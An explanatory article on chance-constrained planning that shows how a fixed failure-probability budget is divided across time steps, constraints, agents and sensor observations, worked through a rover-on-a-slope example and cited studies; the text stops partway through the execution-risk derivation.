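# Dividing a fixed risk budget among futures an agent cannot yet tell apart

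## One limit on failure, several possible futures

Chance-constrained planning is a way of choosing actions when no useful plan is perfectly safe. A designer sets a risk budget, which is the largest acceptable probability of failure over a whole task, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest expected reward among those that stay within it. A plan usually has to allow for several contingencies, meaning possible states of the world or courses of events. It can run more risk in some contingencies than in others as long as the total stays within the budget, and each way of dividing the budget is called a risk allocation. The division is hardest when the agent has to start acting before it knows which contingency it is in.

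The idea goes back to *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) by Charnes and Cooper, who were looking for decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty. Their 1963 paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, defines the method as one that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits".

Three comparisons help in judging how well such a division works. The first is with control engineering and operations research, where a budget is mostly divided over time steps and separate constraints. This comparison shows which parts of the problem would exist even if the agent learned nothing along the way. The second is with space missions, which show how engineers apportion a probability of failure in practice. The third is between the planner's model and a world that differs from it, and it shows how well the risk limit holds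 when the planner's probabilities were wrong from the start.

### A rover at the foot of a slope

For example, a rover might have to decide whether to cross a slope. The ground is firm with probability 90% and loose with probability 10%. The rover can cross fast, cross slowly or stop where it is. Its risk budget is 1%.

| Action | Value | Chance of failure on firm ground | Chance of failure on loose ground |
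| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross fast | 10 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Cross slowly | 6 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Stop | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A crossing earns its full value even if it fails. The rover might transmit its measurements as it drives, for example, so that it has already earned its 10 if it tips over at the far edge. This assumption keeps reward separate from risk and hardly affects the numbers. If a failed crossing earned nothing, the fast crossing would be worth 9.76 on average and the slow one 5.98.

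The rover also has a sensor that reports "firm" or "loose" and is right 90% of the time on either kind of ground. For now, the sensor is off.

### Hidden state, belief and policy

The state of the world is whatever about the situation affects what happens next. For the rover, it is the ground, which the rover can only infer from observations such as sensor readings. These depend on the state but may be misleading. The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and a reward for each action in each state.

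Since the agent does not know the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot knows that it is not at the goal, so it begins with a belief of one third on each of the other squares. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten. Otherwise it moves west, and if a wall blocks the way it stays put. If the robot started on the first square, it is now probably on the second. If it started on the second, it would probably have reached the goal and seen it. So if it still does not see the goal, its new belief is 10% on the first square, 45% on the second and 45% on the fourth. After another move east with no goal in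 sight, the belief on the fourth square rises to 73.6%, so the robot has learned a good deal about where it is from not seeing the goal.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem with movement added. If the agent held belief b, took action a and then made observation o, its new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all the states s the agent might have come from, T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of making that observation on arriving in s′. The denominator only makes the new beliefs add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a belief computed in this way is a complete summary of the past, in the sense that no further detail of what the agent did or saw would add information about the current state.

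A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face. A branch is the part of a plan that follows one particular sequence of actions and observations. With its sensor on, the rover's plan has two branches, one after the reading "firm" and one after the reading "loose". These branches differ from the two contingencies, firm ground and loose ground, because loose ground sometimes produces the reading "firm". The rover chooses its action based on the reading, but its chance of failure depends on the ground.

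### A joint limit over the whole task

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any point in the task. Writing Δ for the risk budget, π for the policy and b₀ for the belief at the start, the requirement is

Pr(failure at step 1, or at step 2, …, or at step T | b₀, π) ≤ Δ

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, state the same limit as a probability of success: the system must stay inside its permitted region at every step with probability at least 1 − Δ. This joint constraint covers all the steps together, but a designer could instead limit each step separately. A rover with a 1% limit on its total risk over ten steps could take a 0.5% risk on one difficult step if the other nine were nearly risk-free. It could not do so under a separate limit of 0.1% on each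 step. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) explains that a joint constraint can make a planner less conservative because it allows risk to be divided unevenly among the steps.

In a chance-constrained POMDP, or CC-POMDP, the planner maximises reward under a chance constraint. *Approximability of constant-horizon constrained POMDP* calls the limit a "risk budget", while Ayton and Williams (2018) call it a "risk bound" in *Vulcan*, a paper on a search algorithm for chance-constrained problems. Execution risk is the probability of failing from a given belief onward under a given policy. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived it for POMDPs in *RAO*. Where the agent can see the state, Ayton and Williams compute it backwards from the end of the task, as the risk of the next action plus the execution risk of each safe situation that may follow, weighted by the chance of getting there. Conditional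 risk is the probability of failure given that the agent has reached a particular branch.

A limit on the probability of failure differs from a limit on expected cost. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) criticizes earlier constrained planning methods for limiting only the expected value of a cost, which puts no strict limit on the chance of violating a constraint. If failure ends the task, as Ayton and Williams assume, the planner can make the two limits equivalent by assigning a cost of 1 to entering a failed state and 0 to everything else, because the expected cost then equals the probability of failure. If the agent continues after a failure, the two can differ. A plan with a 1% chance of hitting ten rocks, and otherwise none, has an expected 0.1 collisions but a 1% probability of failure.

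The rover has only one decision to make, so its execution risk is an average over its belief:

- fast: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.45% + 2.00% = 2.45%
- slow: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.29%

The fast crossing has a 2.45% chance of failure, which exceeds the 1% budget, while the slow crossing stays within it. A planner that must choose one action therefore has to go slowly, for a value of 6. There is only a one in ten chance of loose ground, but it accounts for 2.00 of the 2.45 percentage points of risk in the fast crossing.

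### Why a limit and not a penalty

An older and simpler way to make a planner careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it fails and then maximise what is left. Ono and colleagues call such penalties arbitrary and write that the people with a stake in a mission usually want an explicit bound on the probability of failure. On the Mars Exploration Rover mission, ground operators decided whether to correct the spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) add in *ConstrainedZero* that requirements in aviation and finance often take the form of a target probability of failure, so a user can enter the requirement directly instead of tuning rewards against penalties until the behaviour looks right.

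On the slope, a well-chosen penalty would work. With a penalty of M for failing, the fast crossing is worth 10 − 0.0245M and the slow one 6 − 0.0029M. The planner goes slowly for any M between about 185 and 2,069, so a designer who picked 500 would get the behaviour that the 1% budget requires. But if something interesting turned up and made the fast crossing worth 30, the planner would send the rover across fast with the same penalty, at a risk of 2.45%. Under the limit, it would still go slowly. Ayton and Williams make the general point that the right penalty depends on the rewards and nobody has a method for estimating it in advance, so the designer must solve the problem repeatedly with different penalties and check the risk each time.

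Sometimes no penalty makes the agent choose the best permitted action. Ayton and Williams describe a choice among three actions in which every penalty below 125 leads the agent to choose an action that is too risky, and every penalty above 125 leads it to choose the most cautious one. The risk limit in their example rises with the expected reward, but they credit Undurti and How (2010) with showing that penalties can fail more generally in constrained problems of this kind. The same failure occurs on the slope with a fixed limit if the slow crossing is worth 1 instead of 6. The rover then goes fast for penalties below about 408 and stops for penalties above that. It never crosses slowly, although the slow crossing is the best single action within the budget.

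Limits have critics too. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares them with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of correcting a bad outcome, and concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". One plausible reason for the complaint is that a fixed limit ignores differences in risk below it and allows no risk above it, whatever the reward. If the rover had a third route with a value of 6.01 and a risk of 0.99%, it would choose that route over the slow crossing, more than tripling its chance of failure for a gain of 0.01. Ayton and Williams see the same problem in an underwater vehicle that would pass close to obstacles for samples worth only slightly more. They let the permitted risk grow with the expected reward, by less and less as the reward rises, which keeps an explicit limit but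 is less simple than a single number.

A limit on failure can also reward failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, one with zero cost that leads to an unsafe outcome and one with a cost of 1 that leads to a safe outcome half the time. A planner that minimises cost can lower its cost by deliberately choosing failure whenever the constraint leaves room for it. The paper weights each possible course of events so that the planner optimises over the safe ones. This makes the problem harder, because the weights depend on the whole history and not just on the current state. The rover doesn't have this problem, because its value is the same whether it fails or not. It would if tipping over early avoided the cost of the rest of the drive.

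A limit on failure makes the most sense when someone outside the planner sets the requirement, or when people can't agree on what a lost rover is worth. When people do know how bad a failure would be, a penalty makes better use of that knowledge.

### Contingencies that look alike

The rover would do much better if it could see the ground. It would go fast on firm ground and slowly on loose ground, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The risk would be 0.45% + 0.20% = 0.65%, comfortably inside the budget. But a rover with its sensor off cannot carry out this plan, because it cannot tell which kind of ground it is on.

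Rockafellar and Wets (1987) state the rule behind this in *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty*. If the information available at some time does not distinguish two scenarios, the decision at that time must be the same in both. They group scenarios that the decision-maker cannot yet tell apart into bundles, and call a policy implementable if it gives one decision per bundle at each time. They would let a modeller relax other constraints in a few extreme scenarios, but not this one, which they treat as a matter of logic. The rover has a single decision and no information, so all its scenarios form one bundle and one action has to serve for all of them.

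The game of Hangman shows how the bundles split as play goes on. *Minimum cardinality non-anticipativity constraint sets for multistage stochastic programming* (Boland, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2016) uses a short list of possible words that includes "nest" and "sent". Guessing E or T reveals the same positions in both words, so only N or S can distinguish them. Until the player has tried one of those letters, the next guess has to be the same whichever word the opponent chose. The player's own guesses therefore determine when the two words can be told apart. Boland and colleagues find the same thing in open-pit mining, where what a company learns about the rock depends on where it chooses to dig.

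An agent can therefore divide its risk budget only according to what it observes. It has to choose between cautious and bold actions based on its readings, not on whether the ground is actually loose or firm, and each reading leaves some chance of either.

One way to vary the action without learning anything is to toss a coin. If the rover went fast with probability 32.9% and slowly otherwise, its risk would be exactly 1% and its expected value 7.31. Many planners rule this out. Ayton and Williams cite the argument that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and add that mission planners find a deterministic policy easier to interpret and, if necessary, repeat. Without the coin or the sensor, the rover crosses slowly and leaves 0.71 percentage points of its risk budget unused.

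## Dividing risk over time steps and constraints

A planner has to divide its risk budget even when the agent will learn nothing on the way. Suppose the rover must cross three slopes in a row, and pictures from orbit have already shown that all three are firm. The plan is then a fixed list of actions, but the 1% budget has to cover the whole drive, so the planner must decide how much of it to allot to each slope. Control engineers face the same problem when a vehicle must avoid obstacles throughout a journey, and operations researchers face it when a dam operator must keep several reservoirs between their upper and lower limits.

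### Splitting one limit into many

A joint limit is hard to check directly. If the errors in a vehicle's position follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the probability of staying safe throughout the plan is an integral with up to one dimension per constraint per step. A plan with twenty steps and two constraints per step can need a forty-dimensional integral, and the planner would have to recompute it for every plan it considers.

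Boole's inequality avoids this. For two events A and B,

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B)

because the sum of the two probabilities counts the cases in which both events happen twice. The same holds for any number of events. So the planner can give each step t a share δₜ of the budget and require that

Pr(failure at step t) ≤ δₜ for every t, and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ Δ

The probability of failing at any step is then at most Δ, and the planner only has to compute one step at a time. With N constraints at each of T steps, there are N × T shares, which together make up the risk allocation. Control engineers still use this split. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), for example, adjusts the shares while the system is running.

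Splitting the budget is cautious, so it can rule out a plan that meets the joint limit. When failures at different steps are independent, the excess caution is small. Ono and colleagues cite the result that the gap between the true probability of failure and the sum is then of order Δ², the square of the budget. The sum in Boole's inequality counts a case more than once only when two or more failures coincide, and the chance that a particular pair coincides is the product of two small shares. Over all pairs, these products add up to less than Δ²/2. If a planner divides 1% equally among ten steps and uses every share in full, the true probability of failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.9955%, so less than 0.005 percentage points of the budget go unused. With a budget of 20%, the true probability would be 18.3%, leaving 1.7 percentage points unused.

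When failures are dependent, the planner can leave far more of its risk budget unused. If ten failures, each with a probability of 0.1%, always happened together, the true probability of failure would be 0.1%, and nine tenths of the budget would go unused. Failures with a hidden common cause, such as loose ground under the whole route, come close to this.

### From a share of risk to a safety margin

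For a Gaussian error, each share translates into a distance. Suppose the rover's route runs beside a drop, and its sideways position varies around the planned line with a standard deviation σ of 10 cm. To keep the probability of going over the edge at or below δ, the planned line must stay at least

m(δ) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

away from the edge, where Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. A share of 1% requires a margin of 23 cm, a share of 0.1% requires 31 cm and a share of 0.01% requires 37 cm. Cutting the risk by a factor of a hundred adds only 14 cm, because the tails of a Gaussian are thin.

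Once the planner has set the margins, it moves each limit inwards by its margin and looks for the best path inside the new limits, as it would for a vehicle that always went exactly where it was steered. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ayton and Levine (2016) explain why this works for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The control inputs move the average path but do not affect the spread around it, so the planner can compute the spread at every step before it chooses any inputs. If a vehicle's errors accumulate, the spread grows with time, so later steps need wider margins for the same share of the risk.

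An obstacle in the middle of the route makes planning harder, because the vehicle may pass it on any side. Ayton and Levine's method has the planner pick one side and requires the vehicle to be on that side with probability at least 1 − δ. This is again cautious, because a vehicle on a different side would also have missed the obstacle. The solver now has to search over combinations of sides as well as paths. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* uses branch and bound, which discards a whole group of combinations once it has shown that none of them can beat the best plan so far.

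### What equal shares waste

The simplest allocation gives every step the same share of the risk budget, which is a third of a percent for each of the three firm slopes. A fast crossing of firm ground carries a 0.5% risk, so the rover would cross all three slowly, for a value of 18 and a total risk of 0.3%. If the planner could divide the budget freely, the rover could cross one slope fast and the other two slowly, for a value of 22 and a total risk of 0.7%. (Both values ignore the small chance that an early failure keeps the rover from reaching the later slopes.) Equal shares lose value here, even though the slopes are identical, because the risk left over from the slow crossings can't be used to cross another slope fast.

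In most problems, taking risk also helps more at some steps than at others. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate this with a racing driver who wants to reach the goal as soon as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight. A driver who keeps the same margin everywhere uses some of the allowed risk on the straights, where it saves no time. A better driver stays well away from the walls on the straights and cuts the corner closely, for the same total risk.

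### Iterative risk allocation

The method that Ono and Williams propose, iterative risk allocation, starts from equal shares and moves risk to where the plan can use it:

1. Give each of the T steps a share of Δ/T.
2. Turn the shares into margins and find the best path.
3. At each step, compare the share with the risk that this path actually runs. Where the path touches its margin, the two are equal and the constraint is binding. Elsewhere, some of the share is unused.
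4. Cut every share that is partly unused to α × (old share) + (1 − α) × (actual risk), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the risk that this frees equally among the binding constraints and return to step 2. Stop when the plan hardly improves any more.

For example, suppose the rover passes the drop at two places, with a total risk budget of 1% and α = 0.3. At the first place, it gains by keeping close to the edge. At the second, its best route stays 40 cm from the edge, at a risk of only 0.003%. If each place gets 0.5%, the margin at the first is 25.8 cm. The method cuts the second place's share to 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 0.003%, or about 0.152%, and moves the 0.348 percentage points this frees to the first place, where the margin falls to 23.9 cm. A second round reduces that margin to 23.4 cm, and further rounds bring it close to 23.3 cm.

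The plan never gets worse from one round to the next. Each reduced share is still larger than the current path's risk at that constraint, so the path remains permissible after step 4. Step 5 then narrows the margins at the binding constraints, which can only add permissible paths. In Ono and Williams's simulations, a larger α made the method converge sooner, but to a somewhat worse plan.

They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, using the dynamics of a real one and real depth measurements from Monterey Bay in California. The vehicle had to stay as low as possible above the sea floor for 100 seconds, divided into 20 steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. They compared iterative risk allocation with ellipsoidal relaxation, an older method that replaces the joint limit with a much stricter condition, and with particle control, which plans against a random sample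 of disturbances. They then used 100,000 simulated runs to estimate how often each plan would fail.

| Method | Chance of failure (limit 5%) | Average height above sea floor (lower is better) | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Particle control, 20 samples | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481.2 s |

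Particle control took longer to compute its plan than the vehicle would have taken to carry it out. The plan also exceeded the risk limit, so Ono and Williams reason that the best permissible height lies between 51.1 and 55.2, which puts their own method within 10% of that height.

The comparison with ellipsoidal relaxation is weaker evidence for the value of unequal shares. With equal shares under Boole's inequality, each step would have had 0.25%, and a path that touched its margin even once would have run at least 250 times the risk of the ellipsoidal plan. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the less strict bound. If failures at the 20 steps had been independent, a plan that used all its shares would have failed about 4.9% of the time. The actual rate of 3.7%, which left part of the budget unused, suggests that errors persisted from one step to the next, so that failures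 tended to occur together.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares three ways of dividing one risk budget over a planning horizon, with shares that increase, stay equal or decrease from step to step, and measures how large a control input each allows. Equal shares allowed an average input of 0.333, while increasing shares raised it by 5% to 0.349 and decreasing shares lowered it by 29% to 0.237. In this comparison, risk was therefore most useful late in the horizon. The average probability of exceeding the true limit was 1.2% with equal shares, 1.7% with increasing shares and 0.3% with decreasing shares.

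A second paper from 2008, Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proves that finding the best shares is a convex problem in the simplest case, where the system is linear with Gaussian noise, the cost is convex and the budget is at most 50%. Any weighted average of two permissible solutions is then also permissible and costs no more than the same weighted average of their costs, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The proof uses the fact that when a planner averages two allocations, the margins it needs are no wider than the average of the original margins.

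Iterative risk allocation can still stop too early. It moves risk only from constraints that don't use all of theirs, so it halts once every constraint is binding, even if moving risk from one to another would lower the cost. Ono and Williams also describe a subgradient method, which follows the slope of the cost and avoids this problem, but it converges slowly and needs derivatives that are hard to compute.

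The problem gets harder when the controller corrects errors along the way. Feedback narrows the spread around the planned path, so the width of a margin now depends on both the share and the controller, and optimising them together is no longer convex. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, alternate between solving for the controller with the shares fixed and adjusting the shares. They apply this to one spacecraft approaching another, and their plans tend to leave more spread at the end than earlier methods did, while keeping to the same limit.

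### The price of risk

Iterative risk allocation has no way to compare two binding constraints. The planner can compare them using the marginal reward of risk, which is the reward gained from a small increase in the risk budget, per unit of added failure probability. It can calculate this separately for each step. If the marginal reward is higher at one step than at another, the planner can improve the plan without exceeding the budget by moving a little risk from the second step to the first. At the best division, no such move is left, so the marginal reward is the same at every step where the plan takes risk.

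For Gaussian errors, the benefit per unit of extra risk at a step is the value of being one unit of distance closer to the limit, divided by the density of the error at the margin. This density is low when the step's share of the risk is small, so a little extra risk lets the agent move much closer to the limit. Beside the drop, an extra 0.01 percentage points lets the rover move about 0.3 cm closer to the edge if the share was 0.1%, but only about 0.04 cm closer if it was 1%. A place where a centimetre is worth eight times as much as elsewhere should therefore get about ten times the share, not the whole budget.

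When the choices are discrete, an exchange rate between reward and risk can only guide the division. On a firm slope, crossing slowly instead of stopping earns 6 for 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 60 per point. Crossing fast instead of slowly earns another 4 for 0.4 points, or 10 per point. The planner should therefore allot risk to three slow crossings first, and then make one of them fast. That leaves 0.3 points, which is too little to make a second crossing fast, so this part of the budget goes unused even though more risk could still earn more.

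A price of risk works like the penalty for failure discussed earlier, except that the planner derives it from the budget, so the designer does not have to guess it. A price of 10 per percentage point equals a penalty of 1,000 for a certain failure. Ono and colleagues use this in dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the task. They apply the same penalty to every step at which the system is outside its permitted region, find the best policy for that penalty, and raise or lower the penalty until the total risk fits the budget. This typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. They control the expected number of steps in violation, which by Boole's inequality is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation.

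### Joint constraints in operations research

Operations researchers studied joint constraints decades earlier. Early chance-constrained models limited the risk of violating each constraint separately. Miller and Wagner considered joint limits in 1965, and Prékopa later identified a class of problems in which the plans that satisfy such a limit form a convex set. In these problems, the uncertainty affects only the side of each inequality that doesn't depend on the plan, such as the demand that production has to meet, and it follows a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian.

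Outside such cases, joint constraints are hard to handle. Xie, Ahmed and Jiang point out in *Optimized Bonferroni approximation* that these constraints generally lead to NP-hard problems, even when the planner knows the probability distribution exactly. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as they grow. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore set out in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* to replace the original problem with a convex one that a computer can solve.

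The most common replacement is Boole's inequality again, which operations researchers call the Bonferroni approximation. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to a chain of n reservoirs, each with an upper and a lower limit on its volume. It divides the joint risk limit ε equally among the 2n constraints, so each gets ε/2n, and turns each constraint into a Gaussian margin on the inflow. With five reservoirs and a joint risk limit of 5%, each of the ten constraints would get 0.5%. If a reservoir is nearly full, its 0.5% for running dry is of no use, and a planner that could move this share to the upper limit could allow a 1% risk of exceeding it.

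Equal shares are still common. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses them in the standard methods it compares with a new one. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), equal shares are usually chosen because treating the shares as variables typically makes the problem intractable.

This is consistent with the convexity that Ono and Williams proved, because the two results concern different problems. In theirs, the planner's decisions do not affect the spread of the errors, so each margin depends only on its share of the risk. In many operations research problems, the uncertain quantities multiply the decisions. For example, an investor who faces uncertain returns changes the spread of the total return by moving money from one asset to another. The margin is then the product of two quantities the planner chooses, which generally makes the problem nonconvex.

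The approximation remains somewhat conservative even when the risk is divided in the best way, as *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) notes. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) reports a 2010 finding by Chen and colleagues that this can happen even when the constraints are independent, which is consistent with the small loss calculated above. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) supports the approximation for strict limits, because the objective value of the approximate solution scales in the same way as that of the exact one as the permitted probability of failure shrinks towards zero.

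Other approximations can be worth the extra effort when limits are looser or constraints are strongly dependent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review, describes one by Chen and colleagues that outperforms the Bonferroni approximation, and another by Zymler and colleagues that outperformed both on a reservoir problem. The second method uses conditional value at risk, an average over the worst outcomes, so it accounts for how badly a plan violates a constraint. Both methods guard against every distribution in a set. For some such sets the Bonferroni approximation is itself exact, and *Distributionally Robust Frequency Constrained Scheduling for an Integrated Electricity-Gas System* (2021) uses this result to divide risk among wind farms.

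In *Approximating Two-Stage Chance-Constrained Programs with Classical Probability Bounds*, Singh and Watson use upper and lower bounds on the probability that at least one constraint fails. These bounds give a range that must contain the best achievable value. They found that stronger correlation between the uncertainties tended to make the models harder to solve.

Their problems have two stages, so the planner can make a second decision once the uncertainty has resolved. An outcome counts as a failure only if the second decision cannot repair it. The dam operator, for example, might commit to an electricity output in the morning and adjust water releases once the rain has fallen. Because some bad outcomes can now be repaired, the same risk budget permits a bolder first decision.

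### Schedules that are fixed and schedules that react

Scheduling studies report the gain from unequal shares of risk separately from the gain from later corrections. In these problems, how long tasks take is uncertain, and a failure is a missed deadline or another broken timing requirement.

Fang, Wang and Williams (2022), in *Chance-constrained Static Schedules for Temporally Probabilistic Plans*, describe an underwater vehicle that has to collect seabed samples before a plume of hydrocarbons erupts. The journey takes at least 4 hours and the sampling at least 6.5, so the vehicle needs at least 630 minutes. The eruption comes after 900 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 150, and the scientists accept a 5% risk of running out of time. If they divide this risk evenly between a very early and a very late eruption, the schedule has to work for any eruption between about 600 and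 1,200 minutes. No schedule can do that, because an eruption at 600 minutes would come 30 minutes before the vehicle could finish.

A late eruption does no harm, however, so the planner can assign the whole 5% to the risk of an early one. It then only has to plan for eruptions after about 653 minutes, which leaves 23 minutes to spare. The chance of an eruption before minute 630 is 3.6%, so dividing the risk equally would have led the scientists to give up a mission that met their 5% limit.

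To find such a division in larger plans, Fang and colleagues alternate between two programs. The first proposes shares, and the second checks whether any fixed schedule can meet all the requirements. If none can, the second returns the requirements that clash, and the first avoids every division that would cause the same clash. In the example, this would rule out any division that gives the early side less than 3.6%.

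Stopping at the first workable division was fast but produced schedules that took far longer than necessary. Finding a workable division and then improving it was the best compromise. Fang and colleagues tried risk limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and found that improving the division helped less as the limit became looser.

These schedules fix the time of every activity in advance. Wang (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, lets the schedule react to how long earlier activities took, and tests this on construction work on the Moon and on car sharing. Reallocating risk in response to clashes solved an additional 10% of the test cases compared with dividing it equally. Moving from fixed to reactive schedules increased the size of the problems Wang could schedule at least tenfold. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that reacting helps considerably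 more than dividing the same budget better.

### Several agents with one budget

A team of agents can divide a risk budget among its members just as a single agent divides one over time. If the mission fails when any vehicle is lost, Boole's inequality lets each vehicle plan separately within its own share.

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, use the price of risk to set these shares. A coordinator announces a price p, and each agent i chooses the amount of risk Δᵢ that minimises

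Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + p Δᵢ

where Jᵢ(Δᵢ) is the lowest cost it can achieve with that much risk. If the agents together ask for more than the budget, the coordinator raises the price, and if they ask for less, it lowers it. Economists call this process tâtonnement. When demand matches the budget, every agent faces the same price, which is the condition for the best division. The agents never have to reveal their plans or their costs, only how much risk they would take at each price.

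Ono and Williams tried this on two simulated aircraft fighting a forest fire with a joint risk budget of 0.1%. Both aircraft work better when they fly low over the fire, but the objective penalizes each unit of height 100 times as heavily for the water tanker as for the reconnaissance aircraft. The market allocated 99.2% of the budget to the tanker and 0.8% to the other aircraft. The tanker used 99.9% of its share at the two steps when it was above the fire. The total objective value was within 0.01% of what a central planner achieved.

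The market was also faster than the central planner, provided the coordinator adjusted the price well. Raising the price in proportion to excess demand was slow, so Ono and Williams used Brent's method, a standard way of finding where a function crosses zero. The times below are averages over ten random problems.

| Number of agents | Central planner | Market, proportional price changes | Market, Brent's method |
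| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

The market still slows down as the team grows, mainly because each round has to wait for the slowest agent to finish its calculation.

These results depend on costs that fall smoothly as an agent takes more risk. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) applies the idea to agents that choose among separate routes on a map and must avoid each other. The planner learns the map, including the length and risk of each connection, from the agents' experience. When an agent cannot find a route within its share of the risk budget, the planner redistributes the budget. It can do this with a simple scheme that takes budget from agents that can manage with less and gives the others the minimum they need. Alternatively,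 it can use a market, where each agent minimises the length of its path plus the price of risk times the risk it takes.

Parimi and Williams tested both schemes on 1,500 problems with five or ten agents. Under the tightest budget, which was just enough for the safest set of routes, the simple scheme succeeded in 74% of cases in a two-dimensional environment and 76% in simulated indoor scenes. The market succeeded more often, and with a slightly larger budget both schemes succeeded in close to 100% of cases. The market also found shorter paths when there was risk to spare.

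In a separate comparison, a planner that gave every agent a fixed, equal share of the risk never succeeded at any budget, because the whole team fails if one agent needs more than its share. Starting with equal shares worked well when the planner could change them later, and more elaborate starting divisions were hardly any better.

With separate routes, the problem is no longer convex, so both schemes can miss a workable division or settle for a poor one. "Risk" here is a learned score that adds up how close the agents come to obstacles, so the budget limits their total exposure to danger rather than the probability of a collision.

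## Dividing risk over what the agent may observe

When the agent can learn along the way, the planner can also divide the risk budget among the observations the agent may make. Once the rover switches on its sensor, it still makes only one decision, but it can plan a different action for each reading. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana (2016), in *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, describes such plans as a way to keep an agent safe with high probability without making it take the least risky option every time.

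There is an 81% chance that the ground is firm and the sensor correctly reads "firm", and a 1% chance that the ground is loose and the sensor wrongly reads "firm". The total probability of a "firm" reading is therefore 82%, and the ground is loose in only one of every 82 such cases. The probability of a "loose" reading is 18%, with 9% from each kind of ground, so after that reading the ground is equally likely to be firm or loose.

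| Reading | Probability | Belief that the ground is loose | Conditional risk, fast | Conditional risk, slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "firm" | 82% | 1.2% | 0.74% | 0.12% |
| "loose" | 18% | 50% | 10.25% | 1.05% |

The planner finds a plan's total risk by multiplying each branch's conditional risk by its probability and adding the results. Going fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose" gives 0.82 × 0.74% + 0.18 × 1.05%, or 0.605% + 0.189%.

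| After "firm" | After "loose" | Total risk | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Fast | 2.45% | 10 |
| Fast | Slow | 0.794% | 9.28 |
| Fast | Stop | 0.605% | 8.2 |
| Slow | Fast | 1.946% | 6.72 |
| Slow | Slow | 0.29% | 6 |

The best plan within the 1% budget is to go fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose". The sensor raises the value from 6 to 9.28, close to the 9.6 the rover would earn if it could see the ground. About a quarter of the remaining risk comes from loose ground that the sensor mistakes for firm, although this mistake happens only 1% of the time.

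### The execution-risk recursion

In a longer task, the agent acts and observes many times, so its plan forms a tree. Each belief leads to one action, and each possible observation that follows leads to a new belief. Santana and colleagues derived a formula for computing the execution risk of such a plan from the ends of the tree back to the start. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) set out the derivation and extend it to continuous observations, such as distances.

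In this model, having failed is one of the possible states. The rover's state, for example, includes both the kind of ground and whether the rover has tipped over. A belief b can therefore give some probability r(b) to the agent having failed at the current step, which is the immediate risk. To survive, the agent has to be safe now and also stay safe afterwards:

1 − er(b, π) = (1 − r(b)) × Pr(safe from the next step on | safe now)

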